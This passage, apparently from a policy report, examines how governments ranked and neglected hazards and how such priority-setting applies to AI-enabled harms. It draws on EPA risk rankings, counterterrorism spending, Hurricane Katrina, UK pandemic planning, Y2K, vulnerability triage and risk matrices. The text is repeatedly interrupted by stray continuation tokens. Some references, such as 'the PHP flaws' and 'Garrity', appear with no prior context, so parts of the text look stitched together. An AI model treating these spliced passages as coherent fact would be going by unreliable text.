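| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Accidental toxic releases | High | Low | High |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates. Accidental releases were an exception, since the public worried about them too.

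Not every mismatch was a mistake. Some risks, such as industrial water pollution, were low because the EPA had worked hard on them, and they might have risen again if it had stopped. That doesn't explain hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even without a long history of effort. Other agencies were mainly responsible for some neglected problems, including consumer products, and the EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air. The experts also left out whether people take a risk voluntarily and whether it falls on them fairly. Someone might reasonably object more to a company's waste dump than to natural radon in their own basement.

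The rankings also relied heavily on judgement. For example, the agency had fairly good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and little or none on hundreds of others. The study measured the size of each risk but not the cost of reducing it. Morgenstern still suspected that the EPA should move resources to the neglected problems, because the first steps against a large risk, such as research and public education, usually cost little for what they achieve.

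He blames much of the mismatch on how the agency made decisions. Its officials argued over small increases and cuts to each programme and seldom compared programmes. Older programmes had staff to defend them and years of data to justify their budgets, while new problems had neither. Nine major laws gave the EPA more duties than it could afford, with no guidance on which to drop. Congress did not accept "higher priority" work elsewhere as an excuse for missing a deadline.

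The Wilson Quarterly's *Learning Lessons* (1987) says that Congress, in the Clean Air Act of 1970, treated smog as seriously as airborne lead and arsenic, which were much more dangerous. It argues that pressure to solve every problem at once left the EPA less able to solve any of them. This is a historian's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits Morgenstern's account from inside the agency.

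The comparison changed the debate. In 1990 EPA's Science Advisory Board followed it up with a report, which the agency's *Reducing Risk* (1990) summarises. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended in *Environmental Protection* (1991) that Congress consider relative risk, cost and feasibility when funding EPA. GAO lists that recommendation as closed and not implemented.

### Spending against terrorism

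After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States moved quickly in the other direction and spent heavily on one hazard. John Mueller and Mark Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, estimate that yearly spending on domestic security had risen by about $75 billion. They ask how many attacks the extra spending would have to prevent to be worth its cost. If C is the yearly cost, L the loss from one attack and r the fraction of attacks that the new measures stop, the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed each year has to be at least

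C / (L × r)

A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 would cause a loss of roughly $100 million. If the spending reduces the risk from such attacks by 45%, it breaks even only if there would otherwise be 1,667 of them a year, or more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the spending was far too high, even on assumptions that favour it.

Whether the measures are worth their cost depends almost entirely on the size of the attack. If each attack costs $200 billion, in the range of estimates for September 11, the measures break even if one would otherwise succeed every 14 months. For a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion, they break even at one every 30 years. Someone who takes the possibility of a nuclear attack seriously could accept the formula and still defend the budget. But they would have to show that the money reduces that risk, and much of it went to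 measures such as airport screening.

Large differences also appear within aviation security, where such disagreements matter less. Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and air marshals about $180 million. Both measures protect against the same hijackers. Air marshals might deter some attackers not counted in the estimate, but that seems unlikely to make up a more than 200-fold difference.

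### What voters reward

Elected officials have a reason to prefer spending on disaster relief to spending on preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness, such as strengthening buildings before a storm.

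Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Yet each year the government spent around $195 million on preparedness and about $3 billion on relief. A president who shifted spending from relief to preparedness would save the country a lot of money but probably lose votes.

One weakness of the study is that preparedness spending was so small that few voters could have noticed it, averaging roughly $63,000 a year in each of about 3,100 counties. A large, visible programme might win more votes. The study also can't show that vote-seeking caused the low spending, only that voters gave presidents little reason to raise it.

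The same incentive probably applies to many AI-enabled harms. Fraud victims who get compensation know whom to thank, but people who escape fraud because a bank improved its checks don't know they were protected. The incentive should be weaker where officials don't face elections or where a law fixes the budget in advance.

### How many problems a government can take up

Voters can't be the whole explanation, because governments also change course without an election. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) studied yearly changes in US federal spending since the Second World War. Spending on most programmes changed very little, while spending on a few changed enormously. Changes of both kinds were much more common than they would be if budgets adjusted smoothly to events.

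Their explanation is that a government works on many problems at once through its specialised agencies and committees, but its leaders can consider only a few at a time. An agency can keep an existing programme going without them. A large change usually needs a president or congressional leaders, so it is delayed until a crisis or campaign pushes other problems aside. This would account for both the slowly changing budgets that Morgenstern describes and the sudden rise in spending after September 11.

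Leaders' attention is therefore scarce, like money, staff and time. It matters most when threats are new. If AI makes several harms serious within a few years, each may need new laws and a new budget at about the same time, and hiring more engineers won't speed up those decisions.

Some psychologists have suggested that ordinary people are limited in a similar way. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people who worry more about one hazard worry less about others. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) reported that as Argentine farmers became more worried about politics, they became less worried about the climate, although the climate risk had not changed.

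COVID-19 provided a larger test of the hypothesis and gave it little support. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people before and during the pandemic and found that their concern about climate change had barely changed. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change, but that people who worried more about one did not worry less about the other, which suggests that attention is more limited than worry.

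### Does concern about one AI harm crowd out another?

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains that, for one version of this claim to hold, the warnings would have to increase hype and investment, and that would have to take effort away from present harms. The paper questions both steps, and suggests that ChatGPT may have prompted the investment first and the worry afterwards.

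Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public concern. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

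Each participant joined one of four groups at random. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about what AI was capable of causing. Because these ratings seemed to mix likelihood with significance, participants in the later experiments also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

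The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the scale. P is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
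| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. However, its participants rated every statement, while earlier participants rated one of each kind, so a small effect on perceived impact remains possible. In the first experiment, by contrast, the same headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm.

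Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes herself concludes more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

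Her caution is justified, because the experiments did not make participants choose among harms. A participant can rate ten harms at nine out of ten, whereas an official with one vacancy can hire only one person. Reading five headlines at one sitting is also very different from years of news coverage, in which a story about extinction may replace one about fraud. Because the experiments ensured that people saw the headlines, they could not detect the kind of loss of attention that Sisco and colleagues found during the pandemic.

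*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts the result as evidence about individuals, but treats the effect on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Testing that argument would require records of budgets, staff and legislative time. These could show, for example, whether a regulator moved its fraud investigators to work on advanced models or hired new people for that work. Work on one harm is most likely to crowd out work on another when both need the same specialists, as cyber defence and AI evaluation do. This could happen even if the public cared equally about both harms.

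### Whether the neglect was chosen

Some of the neglect these studies found was deliberate and sensible. The most expensive of the 587 measures was a limit on chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per year of life saved. Graham cited it as an example of wasteful regulation, but Heinzerling points out that the EPA never proposed it. Officials often rejected the worst rules because they thought the costs exceeded the benefits.

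Most of the harmful neglect looks accidental. Nobody chose to leave a fifth of black newborns without a cheap test in order to pay for better filters at phosphorus plants. Different people controlled the two budgets, and nobody had to compare them. EPA officials who could have made such comparisons seldom did. Congress deliberately refused to rank the agency's duties, and when the money ran out, the agency neglected some that nobody had chosen to drop.

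This evidence comes mostly from the United States between the 1970s and the early 2000s, and motives are hard to observe. An official may, for example, have decided to ignore radon and found it safer not to say so. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a gap in today's defences against AI reflects anyone's judgement that the threat is small. Tengs and Graham also found that the same money, spent differently, could save about twice as many years of life, and the gain is still large after allowing for Heinzerling's main objection. A government that has never compared its programmes may therefore be able to cover a neglected threat by moving money from measures that achieve little, before it has to choose a threat to abandon.

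## What happened when societies concentrated on some hazards and neglected others?

A government that has moved money out of wasteful programmes may still face more hazards than it can cover. In most accounts, concentrating on some hazards failed in the first three cases below and succeeded in the last two. People remember all five because of how they turned out, so the cases can't show how often neglecting a hazard works, but they may show what its success depends on.

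| Case | Favoured | Neglected | Deliberate? | What followed | How much the choice explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency management, 2001–2005 | Terrorism | Natural disasters | Partly | Slow, understaffed response to Hurricane Katrina | Some of the slow response, little of the flooding |
| UK pandemic planning to 2020 | Influenza | Other pandemic diseases | Partly | No suitable plan for COVID-19 | Some, but nobody has measured it |
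| US medical stockpile to 2020 | Anthrax and smallpox | Masks and general supplies | Mostly not | Severe shortages | Much of the stockpile's shortage, an unknown share of deaths |
| Year 2000 repairs | Critical systems | Other systems | Yes | Few serious failures | Disputed |
| Repair of software flaws | Flaws that attackers are likely to use | The rest | Yes | Attackers never use most neglected flaws | Much, though the evidence concerns prediction more than damage |

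### Terrorism before Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters of every kind, into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Grants for police, fire and ambulance services grew quickly, mostly to prepare for terrorism. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) counted almost $2.4 billion in the 2005 budget for three programmes aimed at terrorist attacks, compared with about $960 million for programmes covering all hazards. Combined funding for the two largest terrorism programmes rose from about $130 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion in 2005. Twelve of the 15 emergencies that DHS used for planning were terrorist attacks.

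*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House of Representatives committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes how the focus on terrorism affected local services. The head of homeland security in New Orleans asked to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats so that fire and police crews could rescue people from floods, but the request was refused. Alabama held about 50 training exercises a year, and federal funding rules required almost all of them to involve terrorism. In April 2005, four months before Katrina, the president of the National Emergency Management Association told Congress that if a hurricane season like 2004's came five years later, "we will fail the way we are going".

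By then about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors. One of its national response teams once had about 125 hand-picked members who trained together regularly. Money for the teams ran out after 2002, and the exercises stopped. Federal coordinators in Mississippi and Louisiana told the committee that they never had enough qualified staff.

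DHS officials replied that cities could use the grants for natural disasters as long as the equipment would also help in a terrorist attack. In 2004, the grants paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, including $925 million for radios that let different services talk to each other. GAO gave this defence some support when it found that 30 of the 36 capabilities DHS wanted emergency services to have were useful for both terrorism and other disasters. Officials also disputed a claim by FEMA's director, Michael Brown, that the agency had lost 14.8% of its basic operating budget, saying that most of the money had moved to other parts of DHS along with the work it paid for.

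Congress and the president had ordered the emphasis on terrorism. But a presidential directive also required DHS to prepare for all hazards, and there is no sign that anyone decided the country didn't need flood rescue.

The focus on terrorism explains only part of what went wrong. Most of the flooding in New Orleans happened because floodwalls and levees failed, often through design faults that predated that focus. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and the Heritage Foundation argues that it never had the resources for a disaster on Katrina's scale. The committee noted that in some respects FEMA did more than it ever had. Better-staffed teams and a few hundred boats would probably have rescued people sooner, but they would not have prevented the flooding.

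### Influenza before COVID-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In the 2019 national risk assessment, the reasonable worst case was 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza but only 200 for a new infectious disease. COVID-19 went on to kill an estimated 230,000 people in Britain (The National, 2024).

The figure of 200 came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which spread much less easily. The government's expert committee had warned that it could not estimate how likely or severe an outbreak might be beyond that example. The health department still used SARS as its only model, which implied that only influenza could cause a pandemic. According to successive risk assessments, the department also had a national plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans from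 two health agencies, and Hallett doubts that a national plan ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that officials could not reasonably plan for everything. They used a few scenarios to identify the capabilities the country needed, and would then adapt them to whatever happened. She said her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. In 2018 and 2019 officials also put some pandemic work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Experts throughout the West had advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is.

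She rejects the argument that nobody could have foreseen COVID-19, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks. Officials had deliberately chosen influenza as their example, but they believed preparing for it would cover other pandemics too, so they did not see themselves as neglecting other diseases. This may be why confidence stayed so high. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that, after the virus had arrived, England's deputy chief medical officer called the country an "international exemplar" of preparedness.

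The influenza plan had faults beyond its choice of disease. It assumed that many people would fall ill and gave little thought to stopping the spread, so a severe influenza might have overwhelmed it too. Hallett says that better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost, but doesn't estimate how much.

South Korea offers a rough comparison with the UK. After MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the South Korean government gave itself powers to approve new tests quickly and expanded contact tracing. By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths from COVID-19. The UK, whose population is only about 30% larger, had recorded more than 70,000. Preparation can't account for all of that difference, because the countries also differed in border controls, public behaviour and the timing of their decisions. But the comparison suggests that preparing for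 a coronavirus was possible and helped considerably.

### Anthrax and the missing masks

The US Strategic National Stockpile holds drugs, vaccines and equipment for health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023) reports that about three quarters of the money spent on supplies unrelated to COVID-19 between 2015 and 2021 went to supplies for smallpox and anthrax. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) puts total spending on non-COVID supplies at nearly $5 billion, so about $3.7 billion went to those two diseases.

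A *New York Times* investigation found that roughly half of the US Strategic National Stockpile's budget had gone to Emergent BioSolutions' anthrax vaccine. *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (Buntz, 2021) puts the share at almost half over ten years, while Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* puts it at more than half of the annual budget. The investigation also described how the company had lobbied for the purchases. Former health officials told the *Times* that masks repeatedly lost out when programmes competed for money.

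In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, the masks that protect the wearer best, and about 30 million surgical masks. Health officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion respirators in a severe pandemic. The stockpile had no nasal swabs for testing. GAO reported in June 2020 that demand for supplies quickly exceeded what the stockpile held.

The government had serious reasons to buy the anthrax vaccine. Congress created the stockpile in response to the threat of biological and chemical attacks, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many* reports that officials thought an airborne attack on a city such as New York could kill thousands. Unlike masks, which hospitals buy for everyday use, anthrax vaccine has hardly any buyers except governments, so without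 public money there might be none. Officials blamed gaps in the stockpile on their limited budget. No large anthrax attack has happened since, but that doesn't prove that preparing for one was a mistake.

A small shift in spending would still have made a large difference. Smallpox and anthrax programmes received roughly $530 million a year. Moving a tenth of that to respirators for five years would have raised about $265 million, enough to buy more than 20 times as many as the stockpile held, at a typical pre-pandemic price of about a dollar each. That would have covered under a tenth of the estimated need, and some of the money would have had to go on storage and replacing expired stock. But hospitals would have had more time to find other suppliers.

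Nobody seems to have weighed that exchange and rejected it. Officials from several agencies were supposed to review the stockpile's contents together every year, but they missed the reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019 during a reorganisation. This lapse shows that the body responsible for comparing threats could stop doing so for three years. It doesn't explain the shortage of masks when COVID-19 arrived, because the missed reviews would mainly have guided purchases from 2020 onwards.

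### Sorting computer systems before the year 2000

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Organisations did not have time to check everything before the deadline, so they repaired the systems that people's safety or the organisation's work depended on. They left many of the others until later or planned to fix them if they failed. In 1997, GAO advised US agencies to set priorities in this way and to prepare contingency plans. About a fifth of the federal government's mission-critical systems were ready that spring, and more than 99% were by the end of 1999.

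Very little went wrong at midnight. The most serious known American failure affected a ground station that processed images from spy satellites, and the station took several days to recover fully. In Britain, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not notice until May. Few people would have put that computer near the top of a national list of systems to fix, but some of its errors led to irreversible decisions.

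The world spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, and people still disagree about whether this was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small businesses that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. He thought organisations should have left most systems alone and repaired those that failed. The computer scientist Martyn Thomas replied that engineers had found and corrected many errors that would have caused serious failures. Countries that started late also depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired.

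Thomas has the better explanation for large, old systems such as those of banks, where testing had revealed real faults. Quiggin has a good case for small organisations with recent equipment. Both views support leaving the less important systems until last. Even if Thomas is right that the critical repairs were necessary, the failures among the remaining systems were mostly minor, and if Quiggin is right, organisations could safely have left even more systems alone.

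### Repairing only the likeliest flaws

Organisations have similar lists of known flaws in their software, but these lists keep growing and have no final deadline. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security specialists, says that organisations fix between 5% and 20% of their known flaws in a month. But attackers are known to exploit only 2% to 7% of all published flaws. An organisation that knew which flaws attackers would choose could often fix all of them in time and safely leave the rest.

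Nobody knows in advance which software flaws attackers will try to use, so deciding which to fix first depends on prediction. Many organisations have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS draws on data about past attacks, published attack code and the features of each flaw, and is updated daily.

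FIRST compared the two on about 139,000 flaws, using attacks that sensors recorded in October 2023. Attackers tried to use about 3,850 of the flaws that month.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws this covers | Share of fixes spent on attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws with a severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Fix flaws with a predicted chance of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

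With the prediction score, an organisation would do about a twentieth of the work and still cover three quarters as many attacked flaws, but it would miss about 1,400. If it can fix more than 2.7% of flaws, it should lower its threshold to catch some of the flaws it would otherwise miss.

FIRST maintains the score it was testing. Its sensors mostly detect attacks that somebody already knows how to recognise, so a spy's use of an obscure flaw against one ministry may never appear in the data. The comparison also measures how well the score predicts attacks rather than how much damage it prevents, so an organisation could cover 63% of attacked flaws and still suffer its worst break-in through one of the others.

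To reduce that danger, organisations combine the score with a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published such a list since 2021 and gives federal agencies a deadline, often two or three weeks, for fixing each new entry. Access controls, network monitoring and backups also give systems some protection against the flaws that organisations leave unfixed.

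### What faster attacks changed in 2026

Attackers were getting faster at exploiting software flaws well before the current AI models. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck found that, of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2025, attackers had used almost a third on or before the day the flaws were published.

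Suppose an organisation installs fixes once a month, and a flaw becomes public at a random point in that month. The organisation will always have installed the fix if attacks begin 32 days later, but only one time in six if they begin after five days. Installing fixes weekly would raise that to five times in seven. An organisation may therefore choose the right flaws to fix and still fix most of them too late.

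Engineers thought the PHP flaws were too complex to exploit until an AI model helped a researcher exploit them. A prediction score may also underestimate the risk from such flaws, because it is based on what attackers have done before. Attackers have also concentrated on a few flaws because reusing old methods is easier than developing new ones. If AI makes new methods easy to develop, attackers can move more readily to the flaws that defenders have left unfixed.

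So far there is little sign that attackers are exploiting such flaws on a large scale, since they have used hardly any of the ones that Garrity traced to Anthropic. AI is adding many flaws that no attacker uses, so defenders have a greater need than before to choose which ones to fix.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already fallen behind the growing number of flaws submitted to the US National Vulnerability Database, which security tools around the world rely on. It used to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry, but in April it announced that it would do so only for some (NIST, 2026). It had fallen behind even though it analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier.

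(NIST also says that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Yearly counts of published flaws, about 18,000 and 48,000, suggest that they rose to 263% of the earlier level, an increase of 163%.)

According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST will now routinely analyse only flaws that are on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, in software that the federal government uses, or in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. It will label the others "lowest priority". It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted a flaw has already given one. Most of its backlog, which had been growing since early 2024, now has no scheduled date for analysis.

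NIST attributes the change to the volume of submissions rather than to faster attacks. SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* quotes Vincenzo Iozzo, who runs the security company SlashID. He links the change to a sharp rise in flaws found by AI, thinks the policy is sensible, and expects that language models will soon be good enough for organisations to rank flaws themselves. Security Magazine, however, quotes a prediction that some scanning tools may give no alert for a critical flaw that NIST has not analysed, because they depend on the database's product lists.

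NIST is neglecting some flaws deliberately, but with some safeguards. Its criteria are public, every flaw still appears in the database, and anyone can email NIST to request an analysis. But NIST admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. A flaw in software used mainly by small businesses may get no analysis until attackers have exploited it and CISA has added the flaw to its list. It is too early to tell how often that will happen.

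### What separates the successes from the failures

Better feedback may explain the successes. Sensors record attempted attacks every day, and before 2000 engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Hurricanes and pandemics give far fewer chances to learn. Still, there were warnings before the failures. Florida had four hurricanes in 2004, SARS and MERS had shown what coronaviruses could do, and the 2009 influenza pandemic had used up many of the stockpile's masks. But there was no routine for turning such warnings into changes of plan. CISA's list comes with a deadline for federal agencies, whereas no similar requirement followed when an emergency manager told Congress that FEMA would fail.

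The cases differ more clearly in how quickly defenders could shift resources to a neglected hazard. A company can often install a postponed fix within hours of learning about an attack, and many organisations had programmers on call on New Year's Eve in 1999. But once Katrina was approaching, nobody could rebuild a response team that had not trained together for years. The UK took months to expand its COVID testing, and American hospitals had to compete for masks with the rest of the world. Hammond's plan to adapt general capabilities was reasonable in principle, but it required capabilities that could grow faster than an epidemic. The speed required depends on the hazard. Monthly software fixes were fast enough when attackers took two months to exploit a flaw, but often aren't when they take five days.

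The losses were also more reversible in the two successes, since most failed computers could be repaired, than in the failures, where people drowned or died of COVID-19. This difference partly reflects how people choose examples, because a failure that kills thousands is more likely to get an official inquiry. The successes also included some permanent harm, as the women in Sheffield could not undo decisions based on wrong results. Sorting items by importance works badly when one that looks minor can cause permanent harm.

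Some societies kept a minimum level of protection against the hazards they neglected and others did not, and this seems to be the difference that governments can most easily change. Unfixed software is usually protected by other defences, and agencies had contingency plans for the year 2000. But the UK could not produce a national plan for a SARS-like disease, and the US stockpile's respirators would have met about a third of 1% of the estimated need. Money alone doesn't guarantee an adequate minimum. The United States was spending $960 million on all-hazards grants when New Orleans could not get its boats. The government would have done better to specify what emergency services must be able to do, such as rescue people from a flooded city, and test whether they could. GAO found that 30 of 36 capabilities were shared, which suggests that this would have taken little from the effort against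 terrorism.

Five cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because the two successes had nearly all of them and the three failures lacked most. The successes also dealt with thousands of small, similar items, so a few mistakes were tolerable. A government choosing among pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI has only a few items, and one mistake could be disastrous.

Still, the conditions rule out some choices. Postponing work on a minor type of online fraud could meet them if banks watch for rising losses, can tighten their checks within days and can compensate victims. Leaving a society with no defence against an engineered pandemic would not meet them, because the first clear warning might be the outbreak itself, building factories and training staff takes months or years, and the deaths would be permanent. Neglecting the risk of permanently losing control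 over AI systems would be even harder to justify, because society might have no later opportunity to move resources.

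## How can priorities be set when the risks are uncertain?

The record of past neglect suggests that a government shouldn't ignore the risk of an engineered pandemic, but it doesn't show how much to spend on preventing one. To decide that, the government has to compare threats, usually with poor estimates, and the common methods can give different answers from the same figures, as in the invented example below. In the example, "damage" means the damage that would still occur with existing defences, and a second $1 billion spent on the same threat prevents a third as much damage as the first.

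| Threat | Chance per year | Damage if it happens | Expected damage per year | Prevented by the first $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Certain | $30 billion | $30 billion | $3 billion |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.5% | $4,000 billion | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| Power grid attack | 20% | $50 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Hospital ransomware | Certain | $8 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |

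### The largest risk or the best buy

Suppose the government has an extra $2 billion a year. Spending it all on fraud, the largest risk, would prevent $4 billion of damage. Splitting it equally between the two largest risks would prevent $9 billion. If the government instead ranks the threats by marginal benefit, it funds defences against the pathogen and the grid attack and prevents $11 billion. Fraud ranks last by this measure, despite being the largest risk, because another $1 billion would do little to reduce it.

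Americans argued at length in the 1990s about how to set priorities in environmental policy. After the EPA compared its spending with its experts' view of the risks, its head, William Reilly, wanted the size of each risk to guide the agency's budget. *Worst Things First?* (1994), edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, presents the debate that followed. Barry Commoner wanted industry to stop producing pollutants instead of having officials rank the resulting risks. Robert Bullard objected that national rankings leave out who bears a risk, since poor and minority neighbourhoods often have several polluters close together. Nicholas Ashford wanted to start where new technology could replace a dangerous process.

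Ashford's proposal is close to ranking by marginal benefit. Bullard's objection applies to that method too, because a dollar may prevent the most damage in places that are already fairly safe. The rankings also depended on who made them and how. Konisky found that differences in the design of these comparative projects strongly affected how they ranked health risks.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, has a popular method for estimating marginal benefit. It rates a problem by its scale, its neglectedness and its tractability. In a version that Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed, the three multiply:

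benefit of extra money = (benefit per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% by which the money increases resources)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose society already spends $5 billion a year defending against fraud, $0.5 billion defending against pathogens, and $1 billion each on protecting the grid and hospitals.

| Threat | Scale: damage per 1% | Tractability: % solved per 1% more spending | Neglectedness: increase from $1 billion | Damage prevented |
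|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | $0.3 billion | 0.5 | 20% | $3 billion |
| Engineered pathogen | $0.2 billion | 0.15 | 200% | $6 billion |
| Power grid attack | $0.1 billion | 0.5 | 100% | $5 billion |
| Hospital ransomware | $0.08 billion | 0.5 | 100% | $4 billion |

The last column matches the first table, as it must. The method helps because people can often judge the three factors more easily than the total. Here, the pathogen is the least tractable threat but ranks first because so few people are working on it.

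Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest opportunities, but it is only a rough guide. If a defence achieves nothing until it is complete, like a vaccine factory, a small existing budget may be a reason not to add to it unless someone can supply the rest of the funding. A problem may also be neglected because competent people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. The tractability estimate should reflect this, but may not.

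### Scores and risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such estimates and use a risk matrix, which sorts threats into a few categories of likelihood and severity. Suppose a government scores a threat's likelihood as 1 if it is below 10% a year, 2 if it is from 10% to 50%, and 3 if it is higher. It scores severity as 1 for damage below $10 billion, 2 for damage from $10 billion to $500 billion, and 3 for anything higher, then multiplies the two scores.

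| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 3 | 2 | 6 | $30 billion |
| Power grid attack | 2 | 2 | 4 | $10 billion |
| Engineered pathogen | 1 | 3 | 3 | $20 billion |
| Hospital ransomware | 3 | 1 | 3 | $8 billion |

The matrix ranks the grid attack above the pathogen attack, even though the pathogen attack has twice the expected damage. A pathogen attack would do 80 times as much damage as a grid attack, but their severity scores differ by a factor of only 1.5. The matrix also gives the pathogen attack the same score as hospital ransomware, although the pathogen attack's expected damage is two and a half times as large.

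*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that such errors are common. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

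This method seems poorly suited to AI-enabled harms, because they range from daily scams to a pandemic that may never happen. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends simple models with actual numbers, which managers then review. Rough numbers can be badly wrong too, but someone can at least see that one is 80 times another. Even a perfect matrix would rank only the size of the risks, so the government in the example would still spend too much on fraud.

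### Defences that overlap

A list ranked by marginal benefit can also fail if the defences affect one another. Suppose the government now has $3 billion and follows the list, adding hospital ransomware to the pathogen and the grid. This should prevent $15 billion of harm in total. But if the grid and hospital programmes would both pay for police to break up the same criminal groups, the hospital programme might prevent only another $1 billion once the grid programme is funded. The three programmes would then prevent $12 billion, whereas replacing the hospital programme with the fraud programme would prevent $14 billion.

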